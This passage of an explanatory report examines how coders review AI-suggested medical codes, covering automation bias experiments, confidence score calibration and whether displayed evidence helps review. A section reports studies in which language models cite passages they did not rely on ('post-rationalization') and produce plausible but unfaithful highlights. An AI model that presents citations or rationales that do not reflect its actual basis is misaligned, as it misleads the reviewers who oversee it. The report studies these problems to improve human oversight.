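| Suggestions accepted | 935 | 965 | 935 |
| Acceptance rate | 93.5% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Unsupported codes on the claims | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Supported codes missing from the claims | 70 | 30 | 145 |
| Total mistakes | 105 | 95 | 245 |

A and C have the same acceptance rate, although C makes more than twice as many mistakes. A perfect reviewer would accept 90 percent of the suggestions and someone who clicked "accept" every time would accept 100 percent, so perfect review and no review differ by ten percentage points. With a more accurate tool, even accepting every suggestion could be fairly safe. If 990 of the 1,000 suggestions were right, someone who accepted them all would let through ten unsupported codes, fewer than A does in the example. To interpret an acceptance rate, managers need to know how many of the suggestions were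 right, so someone has to code a sample of the records independently.

B makes fewer mistakes than A in total but puts 30 more unsupported codes on the claims, so A is the better reviewer for a hospital worried about repayment.

The share of wrong codes a reviewer catches differs from relative self-reliance. Suppose A, working alone, would have left out 80 of the 100 wrong codes, but leaves out only 65 after seeing the suggestions. The suggestions then account for 15 of the 35 that got through, and A would have made the other 20 mistakes anyway. A's relative self-reliance is 65 out of 80, or about 81 percent, if the suggestions didn't also lead A to reject some of the 20 codes A would have accepted alone.

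The assumed catch rates of 65 and 35 percent are plausible. The dermatology physicians kept their right answers about 65 percent of the time overall, but only 35 percent of the time when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment with deliberately wrong AI advice. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

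Each clinician was assigned two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time on their own. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing clinicians a heatmap of the X-ray regions that influenced the model's prediction reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

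Jabbour and colleagues also measured accuracy without AI, so their result shows that clinicians did worse with bad advice than with none. A more recent trial, in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, used a language model but had no baseline without AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

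The physicians given altered recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent. These averages include three cases with unaltered advice as well as the three with altered advice. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the gap in first-choice accuracy on the altered ones was about 29 points, or 37 with the trial's statistical adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

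Some of that gap comes from losing good advice rather than from getting bad advice, since the comparison group had ChatGPT's unaltered answers. Still, a training course didn't protect physicians from the errors in the trial. In a 2026 trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who also saw cues about the AI's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

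*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

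Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 displayed predictions, and a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the wrong prediction in only 12 of those 120 cases.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a right judgement after wrong AI advice about 7 percent of the time, close to the 6 to 11 percent in earlier medical studies. The 7 percent seems to be a share of all 560 AI-assisted estimates, and it would be higher as a share of the cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. The choice of denominator made a large difference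 in the dermatology study, where physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 23 of 736 decisions, or 3 percent, but abandoned more than a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

People can also doubt a suggestion and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. By contrast, Küper and colleagues found little reliance on AI overall in a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists. A survey of how much coders trust their software would therefore be a poor measure of how many wrong codes they catch.

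### How well this applies to coders

Coding errors could be easier to catch than diagnostic ones. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had to infer the cause of an illness from incomplete evidence. A coder checks a written record against written rules, and often one sentence in the record is enough to decide. For example, if the tool suggests a code for active breast cancer, the sentence "history of breast cancer, no current treatment" shows that the code is wrong.

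But having the evidence available isn't always enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes studies in which people made such errors after accessing enough information to see that the software was wrong, an effect called "looking-but-not-seeing". Long records may make this worse, since coders often need more than one passage to judge a code, as in the pneumonia case.

*A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) describes how the National Center for Health Statistics checked the codes on death certificates. Until 1970, the checker could see the first coder's work. The center then had two other coders independently code a 10 percent sample. Studies of other kinds of data had found that checkers who see the first answer lean toward it and so underestimate the number of mistakes.

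The first coder in that system was a person, so the tendency to follow an existing answer doesn't depend on special trust in computers. Today's coder sees the suggested code before reading the record, and so is in much the same position as the checker in the old system. By contrast, a physician who examines a patient before consulting an AI has at least formed an impression.

The wrong advice in the experiments also had no financial effect on the reviewers' employers. In a hospital, an unsupported code can raise or lower payment, and coders may feel less pressure to reject one that raises it. None of the experiments tested whether reviewers challenge suggestions less often when accepting them benefits their employer.

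It is also hard to decide which codes are wrong. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, studied the coding of census and survey answers, such as occupations. Experts disagreed with each other considerably, and when a coder coded the same items twice, sometimes more than 10 percent of the codes changed. Lyberg suggested using the majority view of three or more experts as the true code. Otherwise, reasonable disagreements can count as mistakes, as probably happened in the Easy-ICD trial.

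*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), an imaging study, first measured over-reliance on AI at 15.6 percent of decisions. Leaving out the ambiguous images reduced this to 11.4 percent, and replacing the original labels with an independent radiologist's reduced it to 7.8 percent. In all the remaining cases of over-reliance, participants had accepted the AI's failure to detect disease. The AI raised no false alarms on the remaining images for participants to accept, so this doesn't mean that omission errors are more common than commission errors.

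### Rare errors, quotas and experience

As tools improve, wrong suggestions will become rarer and probably harder to catch. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. Part of the reason may be the time checking takes. If checking a suggestion takes two minutes and one in ten is wrong, a coder spends 20 minutes checking for each wrong suggestion. If one in 100 is wrong, that rises to 200 minutes, and most of the effort will seem wasted.

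The final claims can still improve. If a tool makes 20 wrong suggestions per 1,000 and nobody reviews them, 20 unsupported codes get through, compared with 35 when Reviewer A works more carefully with the weaker tool. Those 20 could involve more money than the 35 if they are on codes that pay more. In the lung pathology trial, the model was wrong only about 2 percent of the time and few of its mistakes did harm, which is a reason not to assume that people stop paying attention when mistakes are rare.

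Workload is the most obvious threat to careful review. At the Scottish pace of seven to eight minutes per case, a coder with ten suggestions has about 45 seconds for each, with no time left to look for missing codes. If managers respond to a faster tool by doubling the quota, the time per suggestion falls to about 22 seconds. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system is generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions are plausible in a coding department.

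The direct evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half the images. The experts didn't abandon correct judgements for wrong advice more often under the limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and the experts gave the AI's number more weight. No published study seems to have measured how American coders' production quotas affect how many wrong suggestions they catch.

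Experience reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, measured automation bias with an index on which values above 1 mean that the AI misled people. The index was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for clinicians with at least 11 years' experience. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong AI feedback cut accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

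The pattern extends beyond medicine. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5 percent for people recruited online. It therefore makes sense to give experienced coders the difficult suggestions. However, if those coders have also used one reliable tool for a long time, they could become less watchful.

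Coders' fear of being replaced might also affect their review, but there is no good evidence on how. *Coders on Borrowed Time*, a trade press article from RACmonitor, describes expensive labor, staff shortages and thin hospital margins as pressures to automate. Coders who feel threatened might look harder for the software's mistakes to prove that people are still needed. Or they might accept more suggestions to keep up with colleagues, especially if managers track speed but not how many wrong codes each coder catches.

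## Do confidence scores direct attention to the right codes?

Confidence scores only partly direct attention to the right codes. Low-scoring codes tend to be wrong more often than high-scoring ones, so it makes sense to look for mistakes there. High scores are less reliable for deciding which codes can go unchecked, because a tool can be right on 95 percent of its high-scoring codes and still get nearly every case of one expensive diagnosis wrong. No published experiment seems to have tested whether medical coders make better decisions when they see a score.

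### Where the score comes from

Developers usually have to convert the probability-like score that a classifier gives each code into an actual probability by checking how often predictions with similar scores were right on past records. *Automatic information extraction from childhood cancer pathology reports* describes such a conversion, which helps decide which machine-assigned codes a person should review.

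A suggested code usually counts as "right" if it matches the one a doctor or coder assigned, but assigned codes contain mistakes too. *Automated Clinical Coding for Outpatient Departments* (Schlegel, Kashyap and colleagues, 2023) compared the codes patients at a Taipei hospital received during a stay with those they received at an outpatient visit within the following week. Of 493 pairs of closely related codes, about 20 percent disagreed in the details. A confidence score based on such codes predicts what the doctor would have coded, which may differ from what the patient's record supports.

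Some tools' confidence scores measure only how well the text matches. *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation*, a study from about ten years ago, defines "confidence" as the similarity between the doctor's wording and stored examples for a code. Its method scored 79 percent of diagnoses above a cutoff of 0.875 and coded them with an F-score of 97 percent. *Automatic ICD-10 coding algorithm using an improved longest common subsequence* reports a similar measure, but the F-score above its cutoff of 0.803 was only 80 percent. Scores from two products are therefore comparable only if someone has checked both against the same records.

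A close text match also doesn't show that a code meets the payment rules. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that a medically plausible code does not prove that anyone delivered the service, or a valid code that the service is covered. In the pneumonia example, the emergency physician's note matches the code for respiratory failure almost word for word, yet the record doesn't support the code.

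Large language models calculate a probability for each word, but not for whether the whole answer is right, so developers have to estimate that separately. They can average the word probabilities, ask the model to rate itself, have a model grade the answer in a separate step, or train a small extra model to predict mistakes. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared these methods on a small model that answered questions, mostly about short passages. It measured how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An extra model that used the language model's internal state reached about 0.88, and the average word probability reached 0.80. The model's self-rating was close to guessing and had only eight different values across 10,705 answers. Larger models may rate themselves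 better, but a hospital should still ask a vendor which kind of score its coders are seeing.

### What calibration means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. Of the codes scored 90 percent, about 90 percent should be right. To measure this, researchers usually sort predictions into bands by score and find the gap in each band between the average score and the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. Suppose 800 codes have an average score of 95 percent and 90 percent of them are right, while 200 codes have an average score of 70 percent and 80 percent of them are right. The error is

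0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If a tool is right 90 percent of the time and scores every code at 90 percent, it is perfectly calibrated, but the coder learns nothing about which codes to check. In the test by Alves and Vermeersch, the model's rating of itself had a calibration error of 0.07, one of the lowest, while the score that ranked answers best had an error of 0.22. Developers can rescale scores that are consistently too high or too low, but rescaling leaves the codes in the same order, so it can't fix a score that fails to separate right codes from wrong ones.

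Calibration also depends on how developers train the model. In *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* (2024), changing the formula that penalizes mistakes during training improved the calibration of a diagnosis coding model.

Confidence scores that are reliable at one hospital may not be reliable at another. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict kidney disease. Each model gave a set of possible answers that was supposed to include the right one 90 percent of the time. Four of the five met that target on data from the original source. On patients from another source, all five included the right answer less than 25 percent of the time. This was a deliberate stress test on a different task, but the result is a good reason for a hospital to check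 a coding tool's scores on its own records.

### Five ways to use a score

The harm from a misleading score depends on what the software does with it.

| Use | If a wrong code scores too high | If a right code scores too low |
|---|---|---|
| Number beside the code | The coder may check it less carefully | The coder spends time confirming it |
| Color band | The same, and the coder can't tell 90 percent from 99 | The same |
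| Order of the list | The coder sees it first | The coder may not get that far down |
| Hiding weak suggestions | The code stays on the list | The coder has to find it in the record |
| Skipping review above a threshold | The code goes to billing unseen | The case goes to a coder, which costs time |

Color bands are easy to read but group together codes with very different risks. If green starts at 90 percent and the scores are calibrated, codes at the bottom of the band are wrong ten times as often as codes scored 99 percent. *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025), a study of sorting research text into themes, assigns whole categories to bands. One of its ten categories was green, four were amber and five red. The researchers estimated that the software could accept 35 percent of the items automatically, while people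 would lightly check 15 percent and fully review the other half. Medical codes could also be banded by category, since some diagnoses deserve a full review whatever their score.

Hiding codes and skipping review are riskier than displaying a confidence score because they take the decision away from the coder, although CliniCoCo's slider lets the coder choose how much to hide. Some coders may not want software to decide for them. In *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding*, five expert occupation coders used a suggestion tool that could also assign codes automatically, but none used that function.

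### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose a tool scores 10,000 codes at 95 percent or higher, and 95 percent of them are right. The scores look well calibrated, and 500 codes are wrong. Now suppose 200 of the 10,000 codes are for a single high-risk diagnosis, and only 10 percent of those 200 are right.

| | Codes | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk diagnosis | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| All other codes | 9,800 | 9,480 | 320 |
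| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |

The high-risk diagnosis accounts for 2 percent of the codes and 36 percent of the mistakes. A coder who checked all 200 of its codes could find 180 mistakes, while a coder who checked 200 codes at random from the whole group would find about ten. Raising the threshold for every code might not help, because the 180 wrong codes could have some of the highest scores, for example if the model learned the mistake from old claims. The 10 percent is assumed, but federal auditors do target certain Medicare Advantage diagnoses because records often fail to support them.

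Overpayments can be even more concentrated. If each wrong high-risk code adds $3,600, as in the earlier risk adjustment example, and the other wrong codes add an average of $200 each, the high-risk diagnosis accounts for $648,000 of the $712,000 total, or 91 percent.

A better rule would set the threshold for each diagnosis according to how often the tool gets it wrong and how much a mistake costs. On financial grounds alone, a check is worth doing if

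chance of a mistake × payment effect > cost of the check.

Suppose a check costs $2 of a coder's time and always catches the mistake. For a code that adds $20, checking pays off if the chance of a mistake is above 10 percent, so coders could reasonably skip codes with a calibrated score above 90 percent. For a code that adds $3,600, the break-even chance is about 0.06 percent. No coding tool is likely to have scores accurate enough to show that the risk is below that level, so a coder should see every one of those codes. The formula leaves out legal penalties, which are a reason to review more codes. It would also exempt codes that don't affect payment, although the hospital still has to report those correctly.

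Setting a threshold for each diagnosis takes a lot of data. Checking 20 cases is enough to reveal that a diagnosis is right only 10 percent of the time, since about 18 would be mistakes. Showing that a diagnosis is safe takes many more. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, a hospital would need about 300 checked cases without a single mistake (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), including some that skipped review. Many codes are too rare for this. Schlegel and colleagues had more than 7 million outpatient notes, yet half of the diagnosis codes had five or fewer training examples. For rare codes, a hospital could pool similar diagnoses or send every case to a coder.

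Separate thresholds seem to help where there is enough data. In *THCM-CAL* (2025), which predicts patients' diagnosis codes as a measure of clinical risk, adjusting the threshold for each code reduced overprediction of common codes and underprediction of rare ones.

### How many cases could skip review?

Schlegel and colleagues tested a rule for exempting whole outpatient notes from review. A note qualified if every code the model assigned scored above 95 percent and every other code scored below 10 percent. The researchers wanted no more than 5 percent of the exempted notes to contain a mistake. With scores calibrated separately for each code, 17 percent of all notes could skip review. The model had coded about a third of the notes exactly right, so about half of those could skip review.

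A current model would probably do better. But these notes were short and averaged 2.3 codes each, while records in a widely used collection of American hospital stays have about 16. A rule that requires every code to score highly would exempt fewer of those records from review.

The 10 percent limit is meant to catch missing codes, but it can fail for rare diseases. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. Their main model's average calibration error was 2.08 percentage points overall, but 49.20 points among patients who had the condition. The researchers treat this as severe miscalibration, though some of the gap is unavoidable. If 7 percent of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a score of 7 percent, the model is perfectly calibrated overall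 but 93 points too low for every patient with the disease. A rule that treats any score below 10 percent as a safe "no" would miss all of those patients.

Lechuga López and colleagues also had the model set aside its least certain predictions, as if referring them to an expert. On the remaining cases, the average ranking score, where 0.5 again means guessing, fell from 0.739 to 0.705, when it should have risen. Part of the fall may be due to the measure itself, which becomes unstable when few patients with the condition remain.

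### Does sending doubtful cases to experts work?

Having people review the codes with low confidence scores can catch mistakes with little reviewing effort, but it misses those the model is confident about. The evidence comes from related kinds of coding. In *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions that medical students asked a simulated patient into 12 categories used for research rather than billing, such as routine background questions. A small language model classified 500 lines of dialogue, and an expert reviewed any line that had a confidence score below 0.6 or fell into a rare category.

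The rule sent 44 lines to the expert, who corrected 21 of them in about 45 minutes. Agreement with the reference answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.62 to 0.66. It would have reached 0.70 in an ideal case where experts reviewed all the low-confidence lines. When GPT-4o made the decisions instead of the expert, agreement stayed at 0.62.

Almost half of the flagged lines needed correction, so the rule was good at finding doubtful cases. But agreement of 0.70 is still far from complete, which means the model had scored many incorrect lines confidently, and an expert who sees only the flagged lines can't correct those.

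*Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (2024) describes software that assigns standard codes to clinical trial data, a task closer to medical coding. In a simulation, sending the most uncertain codes to a human reviewer improved accuracy more than sending the same number chosen at random, especially for uncommon codes. The simulation assumed that the reviewer was always right, but real reviewers make mistakes.

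### Do reviewers decide better when they see the score?

The evidence is mixed, and none of it comes from medical coders. The coder trials described earlier did not test the score separately from the tools' other features.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 150 members of the public used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity, and 175 others decided whether to approve loans. Each person saw 20 cases with probabilities from one of five versions of the software. Calibration cut the error in the rain forecasts from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, but people trusted and followed the calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts to a similar degree. The loan results were similar.

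People followed the predictions more closely when the researchers adjusted the calibrated numbers to allow for how people misjudge probabilities, for example by showing likely events as more likely than they were. This would be a bad idea in medical coding, because following a score more closely doesn't make the decision right, and a hospital would struggle to defend a screen that overstated how reliable its codes were.

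Nizri and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which seeing the model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it. This was not enough to improve the decisions that people and the model made together, partly because people can correct the model only if they know something it doesn't. Coders have such knowledge because they know the coding rules and can open the rest of the record.

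People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they find out quickly when it was wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, with its confidence score as the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants saw the correct answer after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 percent in the first ten rounds to 87 percent in the last ten. When high confidence instead meant the AI was probably wrong, 44 percent of participants failed to adapt. Coders rarely get such quick feedback. An insurer may reject a claim weeks later, an audit may take years, and coders probably never learn about most wrong codes.

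In studies of clinicians, the size of the effect varies a lot. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who could see the AI's certainty rated their own confidence at 7.82 on average when that certainty was high and 7.69 when it was low, a tiny difference. By contrast, *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode only 1.7 percent of predictions scored between 90 and 99 percent. An override rate, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show whether the clinicians were right to agree, although the study presents this one as a success.

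Some research favors displaying a score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnostic accuracy more when it came with confidence scores. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, however, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and the effect of confidence varied substantially with the quality of the AI's explanation.

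## Does showing the supporting text make review more reliable?

Showing the supporting text probably makes review faster, and it seems to help people accept correct suggestions. It may also make wrong suggestions harder to reject, because a passage can look like good evidence for a code that the full record doesn't support. No published experiment seems to have compared coders who see the supporting passage with coders who see the same suggestions without it. The best evidence comes from tests of the software and from experiments with physicians and fact-checkers.

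### Five levels of provenance

A tool can link a code to the record in more or less detail. The table uses the example of the woman with pneumonia, whose emergency physician wrote "possible acute respiratory failure" on the first evening.

| Level | What the screen shows | What the coder can check |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Emergency department note | Whether the note exists and belongs to this patient |
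| Encounter, date and author | First evening of the stay, emergency physician | Whether the note is from the right stay and its author can make a diagnosis |
| Exact passage | "possible acute respiratory failure" | Whether those words are in the note |
| Coding rule | A "possible" diagnosis counts only if it is still listed at discharge | Whether the passage is enough, and which other document to open |
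| Written rationale | "Respiratory failure documented and treated with oxygen" | Whether the argument for the code holds |

The coding rule is the most useful level in this case because it directs the coder to the discharge summary, where the diagnosis doesn't appear. But the tool has to show the version of the rule in force at the time of the visit or stay, because the claim has to follow that version. CMS and NCHS issued versions of the diagnosis coding guidelines in both April and October 2026.

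The written rationale needs the most caution because the software composes it, whereas the document name, date, author and passage can be copied from the record. Everything in the example rationale has some basis in the record, but it leaves out the word "possible" and the discharge summary.

### Evidence that persuades and evidence the model used

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between plausible and faithful highlights. A highlight is plausible if people find that it supports the code, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. For example, if a model suggests a diabetes code because the patient takes metformin, a common diabetes drug, but highlights the word "diabetes" in an old problem list, the highlight is plausible but not faithful.

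To measure plausibility, researchers compare the highlights with passages that people have marked as evidence. To measure faithfulness, they change the text and run the model again:

sufficiency = accuracy on the full record − accuracy on the highlighted text alone

comprehensiveness = accuracy on the full record − accuracy with the highlighted text removed

If the highlights are faithful, the model's accuracy should drop only slightly when it sees the highlights alone, and sharply when they are removed. For example, if a model is 80 percent accurate on full records, 75 percent on the highlights alone and 40 percent without them, the drops are 5 and 40 points, so the model depends heavily on the highlighted text.

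Li and colleagues tested the 200 word fragments that PLM-ICD, an older coding model, weighted most heavily for each code. These made up 11 to 16 percent of the text, but on a set of 50 common codes they were enough to preserve about 90 percent of the model's precision. They matched the human-marked evidence very poorly, with an F1 score of 8.8 percent on the most lenient measure. This is partly because people mark far fewer words, but a test with 50 fragments still scored only about 12 percent. Highlights from Gemini 2 Flash, a general language model, scored 37.3 percent. However, Li and colleagues gave Gemini the code and asked it to find supporting text, so its highlights can't explain why another model chose that code.

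Language models that cite sources have a similar problem, called post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). A model may answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then find a document that mentions Berlin and cite it. If the document confirms the answer, a reader can't tell that the model didn't use it to produce that answer.

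In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage for the same answer. They had a model answer questions from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

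Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a fourth based on other web pages. The test measures how often planted words attract a citation, which isn't quite the same as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model was also small. Wallat and colleagues reported up to 57 percent with a much larger one, but they didn't use Khan and Bhuyan's control, which measured how often the model would have cited the passage anyway.

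For a single claim, it may not matter what the model relied on, because a highlighted passage that meets the coding rules is enough to support the code. Faithfulness matters more to the people who maintain the tool. If a model suggests diabetes for everyone who takes metformin, plausible highlights will hide that pattern until the tool suggests diabetes for a patient who takes the drug for another reason.

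### How well does software find the evidence?

Much of the research uses MDACE, a set of American hospital records in which professional coders marked the text that justified each code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) analyses the dataset in detail. MDACE covers 302 hospital admissions and contains 9,499 marked passages, averaging about two words each. One team of coders marked just enough text to justify each code, while another marked all the evidence in a smaller set of documents.

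Beckh and colleagues tested models that highlight the words with the most influence on each code. They used 61 discharge summaries with 586 items of human-marked evidence and sorted the results into five groups:

- **Exact match:** the highlights are the same as the coders' evidence.
- **Proximate match:** the highlights overlap with every passage the coders marked, and any extra words are close by, within a window of ten.
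- **Partial match:** there is some overlap, but the model missed a passage or highlighted something further away.
- **No match:** the model highlighted only other text.
- **Empty:** the model highlighted nothing.

The best model highlighted at least one of the right words in about 80 percent of cases, though exact matches were much less common. Two researchers read the highlights that contained none of the right words and judged that nearly half had the same meaning as the coders' evidence. Counting those would bring the total close to 90 percent.

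These results don't show whether highlights help coders catch mistakes, because the test covered only codes that belonged on the record. It left out codes that the model wrongly suggested, since nobody had marked evidence for them, but highlights for those codes are the most likely to mislead a coder. The model had suggested the right code in 374 of the 586 cases, so more than a third of the highlights tested were for codes that a coder would never have seen on the list.

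Newer studies have the same gap. *KREL* (2026) describes a system that supplied a quote for all 286 of its correct codes. For 90.6 percent of them, at least one quote contained the words the coders had marked. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, found that 98.9 percent of their model's quotes were word for word from the record, but only 74.5 percent overlapped with the evidence humans had marked. Their model quotes evidence for every code it suggests, yet about 43 percent of its suggestions on MDACE didn't match the coders' codes, so a genuine quote doesn't guarantee that the code is right.

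Some of the highlights that Beckh and colleagues examined would be poor grounds for assigning a code. Models highlighted "ACE", part of the name of a drug class, as evidence of high blood pressure, and "anxiety" as evidence of depression. Confidence scores also didn't help identify the best highlights. The best model's average score was lower for exact matches (0.61) than for partial matches (0.69).

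The coders' own evidence also varied. The two teams assigned 331 of the same codes to the documents they had in common, but the "just enough" evidence fell entirely within the "complete" evidence for only 55 of these codes. The teams followed different coding rules, which may explain some of the variation. Still, a highlight that doesn't match one coder's evidence might satisfy another coder.

### What coders thought of the evidence

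In *MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), coders themselves rated the evidence that an AI system found for candidate codes. The system, built for Chinese hospital records, breaks each code into cause, body site, pathology and symptoms, and searches the record for evidence of each. A second model discards weak matches, and the system recommends the code if the remaining evidence supports it.

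Two coders with two to five years' experience rated the evidence for recommended codes in 100 records. They judged that almost half of it fully supported the code, nearly half partially supported it and 3.84 percent did not support it. Without the step that discards weak matches, about 35 percent of the evidence did not support the code.

You et al. define full support as evidence that lets the coder trust the code without reading the rest of the record. Relying on that evidence alone would be risky in an American hospital, as the pneumonia case shows.

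The ratings also measure how convincing the evidence was, which may differ from whether the code was right. The system was about 74 percent accurate on a larger test set. If its accuracy was similar on the 100 rated records, most of the wrong codes must have come with evidence that the coders considered at least partial support. The coders said that seeing the evidence made them trust the system more, and that they were more tolerant of its mistakes because they could understand them.

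You and colleagues also had two novice and two intermediate coders code the 100 records alone, with suggestions from another model, and with MKE-Coder's suggestions and evidence, with three-week breaks between rounds. Novices were 34 percent faster with MKE-Coder than alone, and their accuracy improved by 8.65 percent. Intermediate coders were 37 percent faster with it than alone, and their accuracy improved by 3.35 percent.

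Both groups were also faster with MKE-Coder than with the other model, by 26 and 33 percent. The evidence may have saved them time, but so may MKE-Coder's more accurate suggestions. There were only two coders at each level, and they may have remembered some of the records, so it's hard to know how much the evidence contributed.

### How physicians responded to citations

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians saw the AI's answers alongside the texts it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. Before deciding whether to change their first answer, they rated whether each text contained enough information to support the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with the AI. Over 736 decisions, 37 physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

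The ratings were a useful guide to whether the AI was right. On questions rated by three physicians, the AI was right 92.9 percent of the time if most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8 percent of the time if they didn't. But physicians' responses to right and wrong advice differed sharply:

| Starting point and outcome | Found a supporting citation | Found none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
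| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians corrected many more mistakes when a citation seemed supportive, but they also abandoned 15 right answers, compared with two when they found no support. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could truly support a wrong answer, which would mean that physicians misjudged the evidence in 23 of the 48 cases in the bottom row.

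Those 48 cases are too few for precise estimates. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 17 to 53 percent for the 35 percent figure and 79 to 100 percent for the 92 percent figure. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the citations may not have caused it. The researchers didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have judged the citations more generously and been more likely to switch anyway.

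The study also had no group that saw the AI's answers without citations, so some physicians might have corrected their answers just by thinking again. Multiple-choice dermatology questions also differ from coding because a coder can check the patient's record. The researchers hid the names of the cited guidelines and textbooks, but a coder who can see a note's date and author may be better at spotting a passage that doesn't count as support for a code.

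In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran an experiment in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was low.

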